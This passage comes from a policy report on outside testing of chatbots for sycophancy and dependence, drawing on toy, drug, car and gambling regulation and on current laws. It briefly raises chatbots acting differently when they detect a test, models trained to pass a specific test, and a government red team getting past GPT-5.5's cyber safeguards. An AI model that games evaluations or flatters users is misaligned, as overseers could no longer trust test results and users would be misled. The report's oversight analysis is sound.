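Injury figures do not settle the matter either. CPSC's *Happy Holidays Start with Safety* (2024) estimates that toy-related incidents in 2023 led to 154,700 emergency-room visits and 10 deaths among children aged 12 or under. Such a total would include a child who fell off a toy scooter, but probably not one who slowly absorbed lead from a toy, because nobody would trace the damage to the toy.

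GAO also cites a 2018 study in which CPSC found that shipments without a safety certificate were five times as likely to contain a violation. That is encouraging, but the certificate may just be a sign of a good firm, since an importer who is careful with paperwork is probably careful about suppliers too.

The costs are clearer, at least as estimates. In the Federal Register (2011), the US government's official journal, CPSC calculated them for three hypothetical toy companies. One round of tests on a fairly simple toy cost $1,114, and CPSC assumed that each toy would need four rounds a year. With samples and recordkeeping, the total came to 1.2% of revenue for a company with $400 million in sales and 11.7% for one with $4 million. A typical profit is about 5% of revenue, so the smaller company would have to raise its prices, offer fewer toys or close.

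The smallest of the illustrative companies made ten kinds of toy and earned $40,000 a year. Full testing would have cost it more than $46,000, but Congress had by then exempted such firms from many of the tests, which cut the cost to 15.6% of revenue. A firm with more expensive toys would spend a smaller share of its revenue on testing. According to GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2011), CPSC never compared the costs with the benefits, although it estimated the cost of recordkeeping alone at about $197 million.

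### Medicines and mental health apps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually relies on companies to test their own new medicines. The company runs trials on patients and submits the data, and FDA staff judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a particular use. Outside evaluators can therefore add a good deal without running any tests, provided the company must submit its bad results as well as its good ones.

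The best-known success concerns thalidomide, a sedative. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence that it was safe, and the drug never went on sale in the United States. Elsewhere it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

But requiring approval also delays useful medicines. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress began requiring companies to prove that new medicines were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that this had cut the number of new medicines by more than half without much improving their quality. His critics replied that new medicines had become scarcer in other countries too. The argument is hard to settle because people who die waiting for a medicine are much harder to identify than people killed by a bad one. Delaying a chatbot raises a milder form of this problem. If a new version handles suicidal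 users better than the old one, each extra week of testing leaves some of them with the old one.

Medical devices often get a quicker review, in which the maker only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This is cheaper than a trial, but small differences can add up over several generations of a device. Testers who compared each version of a chatbot only with the one before could have the same problem. If ten updates each raised the rate of undeserved praise by two percentage points, every comparison might look acceptable even though the total increase was 20 points. Comparing each new version with the same old one would avoid this.

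Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. The FDA regulates software that a company offers as a treatment for depression. It generally leaves low-risk "general wellness" products alone, so a company that sells much the same software as a companion for stressful days may need no approval. *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that the FDA does not regulate most AI mental health tools. Device rules do not protect a man with depression who talks to ChatGPT every night if OpenAI does not offer it as a treatment.

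The FDA asked its outside advisers about mental health chatbots in November 2025. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes their discussion of an imaginary prescription chatbot that gives therapy to adults with major depression. The advisers wanted evidence before sale from people who resemble real patients, including results on measures that suit the condition and counts of adverse events and missed cases. They doubted that people on a waiting list were a good comparison group. They also wanted the maker to keep collecting similar data after release and to make sure that the product did not drift from its intended use.

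They became more cautious when the FDA asked about selling the chatbot without a prescription or letting it diagnose people by itself. For those uses, they wanted high-quality trials run by independent investigators over a substantial period. For children and adolescents, they called for large trials run by specialists and a product designed for each age group.

The advisers listed unhealthy attachment to the chatbot as a risk, alongside worse symptoms and self-harm, so dependence already counts as a possible side effect when a chatbot is a medical device. But the advice has little direct bearing on ChatGPT, because the chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

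### Cars and crash ratings

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet safety standards written by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In one frontal crash test, for example, the chest of a dummy the size of an average man may compress by at most 63 millimetres. NHTSA buys and tests some cars, and it can order a recall.

In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of car before it goes on sale. A testing body appointed by the authority carries out or supervises the tests, often at the manufacturer's site. The manufacturer pays and can choose which country's authority to approach.

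Neither system is obviously safer. Americans die on the roads at a much higher rate than Europeans, but they also drive more and have different roads, vehicles and traffic laws. NHTSA has estimated that safety technologies such as seat belts and airbags saved more than 600,000 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Carmakers introduced some of these before any rule required them, so the standards account for only part of that figure. Still, it suggests that clear standards, spot checks and recalls can save many lives without approval before sale.

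The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 shows the risk of relying on approval before sale. Volkswagen got about 11 million cars past regulators with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Unlike car safety, emissions require official approval before sale in the United States as well as in Europe, so prior approval failed in both places. University researchers found the difference by driving ordinary cars with measuring equipment on board.

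Test results could be misleading in a similar way if a chatbot behaves differently when it detects a test, even if nobody intended it to. The Volkswagen case shows why products should also be checked in ordinary use after they pass. Outsiders could do this with a rented or borrowed car, but they cannot read a chatbot company's logs of users' conversations.

Crash ratings work differently, because a carmaker can sell a car without a good one. Bodies such as Euro NCAP and America's Insurance Institute for Highway Safety crash new models and publish the results. In 1997 Euro NCAP gave the Rover 100 one star out of four for protecting adults. Its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it within about a year. However, the basic design was 17 years old by then and could not have lasted much longer.

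Manufacturers also learn to do well on the particular test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute began crash-testing the front corner of cars on the driver's side, and many manufacturers strengthened their cars in response. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. If a sycophancy test used business plans, a company could train its chatbot to question those but still let it praise bad poetry. This is another reason for testers to keep some scenarios private.

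Ratings may also influence chatbot users less than car buyers, who generally want to survive a crash, whereas many chatbot users like being flattered.

### Online gambling

Online casino games are the closest of these products to chatbots, because they are software that companies can update at any time. In Great Britain, the Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* (2021) requires an approved test house to examine each new online casino game before release. The test house analyses the random number generator, checks the mathematics, reads source code and plays the game. If a company says a slot game pays back 95p of every pound staked, the test house can check this by simulating a very large number of spins.

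After release, the company must compare actual payouts with the advertised rate. The Commission suggests doing this daily, using the previous 30 days of play. A test house audits the company's testing and monitoring once a year.

But the Commission does not require outside tests for every harm. Test houses check whether games are fair, while companies do their own testing for designs that exploit or encourage problem gambling. Those designs are the nearest thing in gambling to a chatbot that fosters dependence.

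One recent case shows how in-house testing can fail. British rules require at least 2.5 seconds between spins on a slot game, partly to slow people's losses. CMS's *Gambling Commission targets software suppliers and operators in latest enforcement round* reports that the game developer Stakelogic found in May 2025 that one of its games took only 1.97 seconds. After the Gambling Commission made enquiries, Stakelogic retested its other games and found 15 more that were too fast. Its staff had been timing the games with a manual stopwatch. The Commission found that the company had been in breach for four years, and Stakelogic paid £122,835 to settle.

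Many of the games missed the limit by less than a twentieth of a second, so the harm to players was probably small. But the rule was very easy to test, and an outsider with automatic timing would almost certainly have caught the worst cases before release. If a company can get a timing test wrong for four years, there is little reason to trust unsupervised company tests for emotional dependence, which is much harder to measure.

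The spin limit seems to have changed how people play. It was part of a set of design rules from late 2021, and the Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* found that people then played slots less intensely and had fewer long sessions. They did not raise their stakes to make up for slower play, and there was no sign that they enjoyed the games less. Although licensees can log every spin, the Commission could not tell whether problem gambling had fallen, because the national health survey had changed its methods between 2018 and 2021.

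Gambling companies pay the test houses, as toy companies pay their laboratories. *Test Houses*, the Gambling Commission's reply to a freedom of information request from March 2026, lists 14 approved firms. A company may choose any of them, and if one fails a game, the company may take it to another. The Commission says that in practice cost and scheduling keep testing with one firm. The Commission reads the reports but does not repeat the tests.

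The Gambling Commission checks a test house's independence itself only when the firm first applies, and leaves later checks to accreditation bodies. It can still withdraw approval if it doubts that a test house is independent from the industry, according to its *Revocation of Test House approval* (2023). Casey (2022) argues in *The Role and Influence of Test Houses in Gambling Regulation and Markets* that regulators cannot do without test houses, which in turn rely on the gambling market for their income. He thinks this raises the question of whether regulation serves the public or the industry.

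Nobody seems to have published how many unfair games the test houses have stopped, or what testing costs the industry in total. RPC's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling* (2017), an opinion from the committee that checks the British government's cost estimates, provides limited evidence on costs. Letting 18 operators release minor updates without outside retesting, subject to the annual audit, saved them a combined £0.4 million or so a year.

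### What has led lawmakers to require tests before sale

Testing rules have usually followed disasters. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing its safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children, and the following year Congress required evidence that new drugs were safe before they could be sold. The lead paint recalls similarly led to testing rules for toys. Public support alone had not been enough. CPSC cites a 1982 poll in which 88% of Americans wanted the government to approve new toys before they went on sale, but it took Congress another 26 years to require even laboratory tests for all of them.

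In both cases, buyers also had no way to spot the hazard, since a parent cannot see lead in paint and a gambler cannot tell a rigged game from bad luck. The harm may also be impossible to undo, because a recall does not remove lead that a child has already absorbed. CPSC officials told GAO that toxic substances can damage health gradually and that such harm is difficult to trace once products have reached consumers.

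About 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads when Congress passed its car safety law in 1966, yet the law let manufacturers certify their own cars, so the number of deaths alone does not explain when Congress requires outside testing. A plausible reason is that there were only a few large carmakers, which the government could easily find, fine and order to recall their cars. In contrast, imports made up 98% of the dolls, toys and games sold in the United States in 2024, and most of those came from China. An American court has little power over a small factory in Guangdong, so it makes more sense to stop an unsafe toy before it reaches the shops.

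### Which of these features chatbots share

Chatbots also pose a hidden hazard, since a user can mistake flattery for objectivity, much as a parent can look at leaded paint without seeing the danger. There have been scandals involving chatbots too, but it is much harder to establish what a chatbot contributed to a suicide than what a poisonous solvent did to a patient.

The big developers resemble carmakers more than toy factories, because prosecutors and private plaintiffs can easily find OpenAI, and it can change ChatGPT overnight. The case for testing before sale is stronger for an obscure companion app whose owner might disappear after the first lawsuit. Yet outside evaluators now work almost entirely on the big developers' chatbots. Judging by the toy figures, small companies would also have the most trouble paying for tests, since testing a chatbot thoroughly costs about the same whether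 it has ten thousand users or a billion. Exempting small firms, as the toy rules do, would exclude some of the apps that most need testing.

The biggest difference between testing toys and testing chatbots is how well the results predict harm. A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy precisely, and medical research has established that lead harms children, so a toy with too much lead is dangerous to any child who plays with it. No comparable research links sycophancy scores to harm. Nobody knows how many more friendships users would lose if a chatbot's score rose by five percentage points, and the same reassuring reply can help one user and harm another.

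Regulators already oversee medicines, whose effects vary from person to person. Penicillin, for example, cures infections but can kill people who are allergic to it. The FDA approves a medicine for a particular use, requires warnings and relies on doctors to choose the right patients. A general chatbot, however, has no single use, and nobody prescribes it. Many versions would also be replaced before the end of a trial long enough to detect whether users become dependent.

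The approach to testing toys would suit the few kinds of chatbot reply that clinicians agree are dangerous reasonably well, because testers can count those replies and a regulator can set a limit. But a pass would be weaker evidence of safety for a chatbot than for a toy, because testers would check only a sample of conversations, and conversations vary more than toys from the same production line. Everyday flattery is more like crash safety above the legal minimum, where published grades have improved cars without agreement on a pass mark.

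Dependence is probably the hardest problem to fit into any of these models. The British approach to slots comes closest, since regulators limit particular design features and then watch how people play. A chatbot regulator could similarly limit messages that urge users to stay when they try to leave, and then watch how people use the chatbot. It would also need the companies' usage records.

None of these testing rules protects people who lose a product they rely on, as many users of GPT-4o did in August 2025. The nearest precedent is a separate American rule under which companies must normally tell the FDA six months before they stop making certain important medicines. This gives doctors and patients some time to find a replacement.

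## What the law requires now and whether regulators have the capacity

A voluntary European code of practice comes closest to requiring outside tests of a model's character. It calls for the largest developers to let outsiders test their models for manipulation before release, but it covers only manipulation on a large scale. From July 2027, California will require companies to do their own assessment of the risks to children before they release a new companion chatbot. Most other enforcement starts after someone has been harmed, and the agencies that can punish a company seldom know how to test its chatbot.

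| Rule | Main beneficiaries | Testing before release | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Users of companion chatbots | None required | None |
| California, Adam's Law | Under-18s | Company's own risk assessment | Audits of compliance |
| EU, ban on manipulative AI | Everyone | None specified | None |
| EU, code for the largest models | Everyone, against large-scale manipulation | Yes | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
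| UK, Online Safety Act | Users of the services it covers | Company's own risk assessment before significant changes | A report, if the regulator orders one |
| China, draft rules of December 2025 | Users of human-like AI services | Security assessment at launch | Regulator receives the assessment |

### California's rules for children

California passed its first chatbot law, SB 243, in 2025. The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Companies must also tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks and keep sexually explicit material from them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). None of these duties requires companies to test their chatbots. The law also exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and stand-alone voice assistants,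 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

The state went much further in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after the Californian teenager Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Raine died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT.

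The new law deals with character harms directly. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must take reasonable measures to stop it from flattering them excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. The chatbot should not claim a special understanding of a child, discourage the child from taking breaks or express romantic interest. By default, a child can talk to it for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits.

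Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the company must also write a risk assessment. The assessment must summarise the company's evaluations of each kind of harm, describe its methods, and, if it used only public benchmarks, explain why. The company must then take steps that reasonably reduce any risk it found. A company that had never tested for flattery or dependence would have difficulty writing this assessment, so the requirement should lead to more testing. But the company chooses the tests, and the law sets no pass mark.

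Two definitions could weaken the duty. Psychological harm counts only if it is severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child". That might exclude a delusion that a chatbot would encourage only in a 16-year-old who was already becoming manic. The limit does not apply to foreseeable physical harm, including suicide. A modification is substantial only if it "materially changes its functionality or performance", so if an update made a chatbot more affectionate, its maker could argue that it worked exactly as before. OpenAI expected its sycophantic update of April 2025 to be fairly subtle, and might well have concluded that the update did not need a new assessment.

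Outside auditors report on whether the company has set up and followed the policies that the law requires, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. The state's attorney general can obtain a report only for cause and must keep it confidential, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), so parents can't use it to choose between chatbots.

According to the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, an earlier draft would have required the attorney general, by 2028, to set rules on who could act as an auditor and how auditors stay independent, and to open a channel for public complaints. Under the enacted text, complaints go to the company instead, and the official summary does not mention rules on who may audit. Without such rules, a company could look for a lenient auditor.

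The law protects adults much less than children. Most of the duties apply only to companies that admit children, so a company that bars them can offer a chatbot that flatters lonely adults without limit. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025 and may therefore not have to do the risk assessment. However, a company that does not want to determine its users' ages can apply most of the children's protections to everyone, which would also benefit adults.

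The industry was divided over the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups opposed it in June (California Legislature, 2026). OpenAI urged the governor to sign the final version, and O'Leary (2026) specifically praised the audits and the duty to address risks before release in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*. So at least one large developer thinks it can accept a pre-release duty of this kind, provided that it runs the assessment itself.

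### Other states and Congress

States introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026. JCOTS slightly overstates how many became law that year, putting the total at 16. Its source, the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), listed 16 enacted measures in 15 states shortly before Adam's Law, but at least two of them date from 2025.

Most of the bills require chatbots to disclose at intervals that they are not human, require companies to refer people in crisis to help, and bar chatbots from posing as licensed doctors. They often also require companies to file annual safety reports. JCOTS does not list outside testing before release among the usual provisions. Gluck and Fryc mark only one enacted law, Washington's, as dealing with sycophancy.

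Federal politics helps explain why so many of these laws focus on children. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to discourage states from passing burdensome AI laws, with an exemption for laws that protect children. According to JCOTS, several states focused on minors as a result. This is a poor reason to leave adults out, since JCOTS found documented harm to both minors and adults.

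An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, but Congress can. One bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would stop states from regulating what it covers, including crisis referrals for minors and reminders to take a break after three hours. It would also fund a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. In April 2026, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte was close to publishing a broader bill that would override state AI laws, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

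OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws once a federal framework exists, but only those that regulate the same risks from the most advanced models. Rules like Adam's Law could remain in force under that narrow override. None of the four federal chatbot bills that JCOTS describes would require outsiders to test a chatbot before release, so a broader override could remove the states' few pre-release duties without replacing them.

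### The European Union

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if a system materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

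A chatbot that invents a midnight deadline to sell someone an unneeded washing machine warranty is using a deceptive technique, but it probably isn't causing the significant harm the ban requires. A chatbot that talked a patient out of taking his medication could cause significant harm, but its maker would argue that it had learned to agree with users in training and was not using a manipulative technique. The ban also requires no particular test, so a company finds out whether it has broken the ban when a national authority investigates.

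The Act's rules for general-purpose models come closer to a pre-launch requirement. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to areas such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. A code of practice published in July 2025 offers one way to comply. Its signatories must all assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

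Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test a model for these risks before putting it on the market. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. A shortage of evaluators could therefore leave companies assessing their own models.

The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. That would cover an election campaign run by chatbots, but probably not a chatbot that praises millions of users' business plans, because nobody is pursuing a strategy. The code's list of risks does not include dependence or personality changes. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and a chatbot that fed delusions on a large scale might count as a risk to public health. But flattery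 takes little capability, and the Act ties systemic risk to a model's most advanced capabilities.

OpenAI says it was the first American company to sign the European code. It had removed persuasion from its own risk framework three months before the code appeared, so by signing it promised to assess a risk that its framework no longer tracks. Meta refused to sign. Many companion apps run on smaller models and fall entirely outside these rules.

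### Britain and China

Britain has no law written for chatbots. Its Online Safety Act covers search engines and services where users share content with one another. An app that lets people publish their own characters is therefore covered, but a private conversation with a company's own chatbot might not be. In February 2026 the government promised to close this gap by making all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content. That would help when a chatbot encourages suicide, but not when it flatters users, because flattery is legal.

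Services under the Act must assess the risks of illegal content before making any significant change to their design or operation. Companies do these assessments themselves, as in California. But Ofcom, the regulator, can order a report from an outside expert and make the company pay for it. It could use this power to have a specialist examine a chatbot after a bad update, though only to check compliance with duties the Act already imposes.

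China already requires something like approval before launch. Providers of public chatbots that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, they must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and have people check the chatbot's answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable. The standard's first category of unacceptable content is anything that violates "core socialist values". The Chinese system shows that a government can use pre-launch testing to enforce political opinions, as critics of official chatbot standards fear.

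In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that also cover character harms. Providers would have to submit a security assessment when they launched such a service, when new technology changed it significantly, or when it passed one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They could not make inducing dependence a design goal, and they would have to give notice before withdrawing a human-like feature. Such notice would have helped the people who lost GPT-4o overnight in August 2025. Chinese regulators often revise drafts, so the final rules may differ.

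### Enforcement after harm

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, has looked at companion chatbots but has not made rules for them. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain what they had done to evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions. In such an inquiry, the FTC can demand internal documents, including tests that outsiders never see. But the inquiry is a study, and a company would not break any rule by admitting that it had run no tests.

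State attorneys general have been more aggressive. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 over designs it called deceptive and addictive. Pennsylvania's medical board followed in May because a character named Emilie presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. According to JCOTS, the state argues that OpenAI's marketing leads ordinary consumers to believe ChatGPT has clinical expertise.

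Cases like Florida's and Pennsylvania's are about what a company or its chatbot claimed to be. It is much easier to prove that a character called itself a psychiatrist than to prove that a chatbot was too agreeable. A company can also fix a misleading claim without changing how the chatbot treats people. If Character.AI relabelled Emilie as a wellness coach, the chatbot could keep validating everything its users said.

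An FTC settlement could still introduce outside testing without a new law. The agency often requires independent assessments when it settles with companies. Its 2012 settlement with Facebook required a privacy assessment every two years for 20 years. But the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, found Facebook's privacy controls effective in the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned during that time that an app developer had passed users' data to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A settlement with OpenAI would therefore need to specify what the assessor must test, because an assessor asked only whether the company has reasonable controls might approve them, as PwC did.

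### Who has the staff and the skills

The bodies that might run a testing regime differ greatly in size and in what they can make a company do. Their published figures are not all recent and do not measure quite the same thing.

| Body | Published size | Power over a consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | About 1,100 posts and $384 million requested for the 2026 financial year, for all its work | Can investigate and sue over unfair or deceptive practices |
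| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, under its old name | None; tests by agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | None; tests by agreement |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | Can demand information, evaluate the largest models and seek fines |
| Ofcom | Nearly 350 staff on online safety in early 2024, with about 100 more planned | Can fine services that the Online Safety Act covers |

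Few FTC staff could work on chatbots, because the agency also reviews mergers and pursues fraud across most of the economy. There is no comparable figure for the state attorneys general. JCOTS describes them as often under-resourced and stretched across many consumer issues, and notes that no technical agency exists to oversee audits or clarify vague terms such as "reasonable efforts". The attorneys general can pool their staff in joint cases and hire private law firms, as they did against tobacco companies. This helps them sue companies, but it doesn't help them judge whether a model is safe before its release.

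The British institute is the best equipped to test a model, but it cannot require companies to do anything. In April 2026 it found a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before release. Transformer argues from this episode that government testing is of limited use while companies have no duty to act on the results. The same could happen with sycophancy if a government tester reported that a new version endorsed delusions too often, and the company said it had solved the problem but released the model to millions of people before the tester could check.

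The American centre has a narrower remit than the British one. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre also had trouble filling its top job in early 2026. Transformer cites a report that the government had picked a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher as director, then reversed its decision while he was going through the hiring process.

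Regulators' skills do not match the work either. Testing for delusions requires clinicians, and Transluce and OpenAI both relied on dozens of them. Many clinicians with experience of chatbots have already worked for the companies, so regulators who recruited them would have to manage conflicts of interest.

The British institute has some relevant experience. Its researchers have tested AI's political persuasion on nearly 77,000 people, and about a third of the people it surveyed had used chatbots for emotional support in the past year. Both projects are about how people respond to AI, which most model evaluators never study, but neither makes the institute competent to assess a suicidal teenager.

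Reviewing companion apps once a year would take a fairly small staff. The California Legislature cites an estimate that more than 100 are in use worldwide. Suppose a regulator reviewed 100 apps a year, and each review occupied two evaluation designers, two clinicians and a lawyer for two weeks. That would be 1,000 weeks of work, or about 22 full-time staff, nine of them clinicians. The FTC or Ofcom could employ that many if a legislature paid for them. Reviewing every update would take far more staff.

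Finding people who can do an annual review, and placing them in an organisation that can act on their findings, is therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of staff required. A health department might be a better place for them than an AI institute. JCOTS suggests that companies in Virginia submit assessments of emotional risk and reports of harmful incidents to the state's behavioural health department. Its officials know far more about mental illness than FTC staff do, though they would need help with the models.

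### Ways to add capacity

The government could accredit private firms to do the testing, as the United States does for toys. It would then need enough staff to check the testers, but not to test every product. OpenAI wants Congress to have the American centre create an "independent assessment ecosystem" for the most advanced models, and accredited firms could test chatbots' character in much the same way.

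Evaluators can't be accredited until there are agreed standards to accredit them against. Graders, prompts and definitions of sycophancy still vary so much that two competent firms could give the same chatbot very different scores. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation. It argues that the blueprint lists third-party audits and comparable reports as obligations, although they are steps in a sequence with prerequisites that OpenAI does not state. If a legislature required audits next year and standards three years later, the first auditors would have to make up their own standards.

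The EU AI Office buys some of its expertise from outside. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing models, and one of the six contracts covered harmful manipulation. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so the company cannot choose a lenient tester.

Ofcom charges fees to online services with worldwide revenue of at least £250 million, which exempts small firms. A similar fee on large chatbot companies could pay for tests of the small companion apps that nobody examines now. Testers would also no longer be paid directly by the companies they test, because the money would go through the regulator. But the fee would have to be set in law, because a regulator that depended on voluntary payments from OpenAI would be in much the same position as Accenture at Anthropic.

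OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*, published in June 2026 shortly before a summit of G7 leaders in France, calls for an international institute on AI safety for young people. The institute could be a new organisation or an existing national institute with a global mandate. It would share evidence, develop guidance and raise standards. OpenAI does not propose that it test products or decide whether a company may release them.

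The institute could still be useful, because the main thing private testers lack is common standards. OpenAI wants independent audits that several countries would accept, which would save companies from satisfying each country separately. But an institute for young people would have no reason to study how chatbots affect adults with mania, and a company that helps design the standard could steer it towards tests its chatbot already passes.

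Some evidence suggests that industry funding doesn't always lead to favourable evaluations. OpenAI's proposal would build on the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, which the OpenAI Foundation supports. In January, Common Sense Media also joined OpenAI in backing a California ballot measure that would have required independent safety audits (Common Sense Media, 2026). Yet in October the group called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk. That product was already on sale, however, and an institute that tested models before release would depend on companies for access unless a law guaranteed it.

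## What reviewing frequent updates would cost

OpenAI changes ChatGPT's models, memory or personality settings about once every nine days. A large company could easily pay for a two-week outside review of every change, but the reviews would delay good updates, including some that make the chatbot safer, along with bad ones. Testers could avoid most of the delay by comparing each new version with the old one overnight and doing a full review only when the comparison showed a possible problem, but they would miss some faults that a full review might find.

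### Counting a year of changes

Between 13 November 2025 and 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced at least 39 changes that could affect how ChatGPT talks to people, not counting models that only make images, transcribe speech or write code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* mostly announce features such as shopping and slides, and its *Model Release Notes* cover some model changes missing from the first list.

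| Kind of change | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New model in ChatGPT | 18 | GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May |
| Revision under the same model name | 8 | GPT-5.3 Instant used fewer teaser phrases from March |
| Change in how long a model reasons before answering | 3 | GPT-5.2 Thinking got less time in January |
| Edit to the system prompt | 1 | GPT-5.2 Instant became more conversational in January |
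| Change to memory, custom instructions or personality settings | 9 | ChatGPT began updating its memories automatically in June |

At least one of these changes was not announced at first. On 10 January OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question, because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It also shortened the "extended" setting by mistake, which reduced the thinking time for users who had chosen a longer one. OpenAI disclosed both changes on 4 February, 25 days later.

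The true total is probably higher, since outsiders can't count changes the company never announces. The main public list in English also omits the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol in July and a 23 April entry for GPT-5.5 that appears in a machine-translated Urdu copy, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — ریلیز نوٹس*. A regulator would therefore need companies to report changes directly.

### Small changes with large effects

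The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on a model's character. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 Instant in December 2025 with what it called a warm, conversational tone. In January it edited the system prompt to make the model even more conversational, and in February it revised the model to sound more measured and grounded. Sam Altman called the February revision "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). Someone who used the same named model throughout could have encountered three different tones in two months.

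OpenAI has not published measurements of how much each of these changes affected the model's behaviour. The best evidence that an update can matter as much as a new model, even when the name stays the same, comes from the GPT-5 endpoint whose behaviour reversed within about two months and from the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

A user can also get a different personality without any change to a model. In March 2026 OpenAI removed a preset style called "Nerdy" and moved the people who had chosen it to the default. It also set five dates during the year for retiring older models. When it retired GPT-5.2 in June, existing conversations automatically continued on GPT-5.5. The company usually keeps a replaced model available for 90 days, but it kept GPT-5.3 Instant available only to paying users.

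Some new models, in contrast, hardly matter. GPT-5.5 Instant Mini is used only after someone reaches their usage limit for the main model. A rule that required a full review of every new model but of no other changes would cover this backup but not the January edit to the system prompt.

Anthropic makes prompt edits easier to spot by publishing past as well as current system prompts for its Claude apps, including a January 2026 revision for Haiku 4.5, a model it had released three months earlier (Willison, 2026). But according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, for current models the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Testers also can't tell from reading a prompt how the model will respond to it.

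### The price of one review

No one seems to have published the price of an outside review of a chatbot's character, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose the review needs the same team as the companion app's annual review in the earlier example: two evaluation designers, two clinicians and a lawyer, all working for two weeks. At an assumed $5,000 per person per week, the designers and the lawyer cost $30,000 and the clinicians $20,000.

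Clinicians could review fewer conversations than one might expect. Kirgis and colleagues ran only 56 conversations, but two people graded every reply, for a total of 2,240 gradings. If a clinician needs two minutes per reply, two clinicians could both read about 120 conversations of 20 replies each in two weeks, and an automated judge would have to score the rest.

The computing cost depends mainly on how much text the model has to reread. If each user message has $u$ tokens and each reply has $r$, the number of tokens the model reads over $n$ exchanges is

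$$nu + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}(u+r)$$

The model also writes $nr$ tokens. With 100 tokens per message and 300 per reply, it reads 78,000 tokens and writes 6,000 in a conversation of 20 exchanges. TestingCatalog (2025) gives OpenAI's launch price for GPT-5.2 as $1.75 per million tokens read and $14 per million written, so the conversation costs about 22 cents. A conversation ten times as long, with 200 exchanges, costs about $14.80, which is 67 times as much. Discounts for text the model has recently processed would narrow the gap.

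Tripling these figures allows for the simulated user and the judge. At that rate, 10,000 short conversations and 300 long ones cost about $20,000, which brings the full review to $70,000. Most of the money goes to paying people, so cheaper models would not reduce the total much.

### A worked example with 40 updates

Suppose a developer makes 40 updates a year, eight of them major releases. All the totals below are illustrative.

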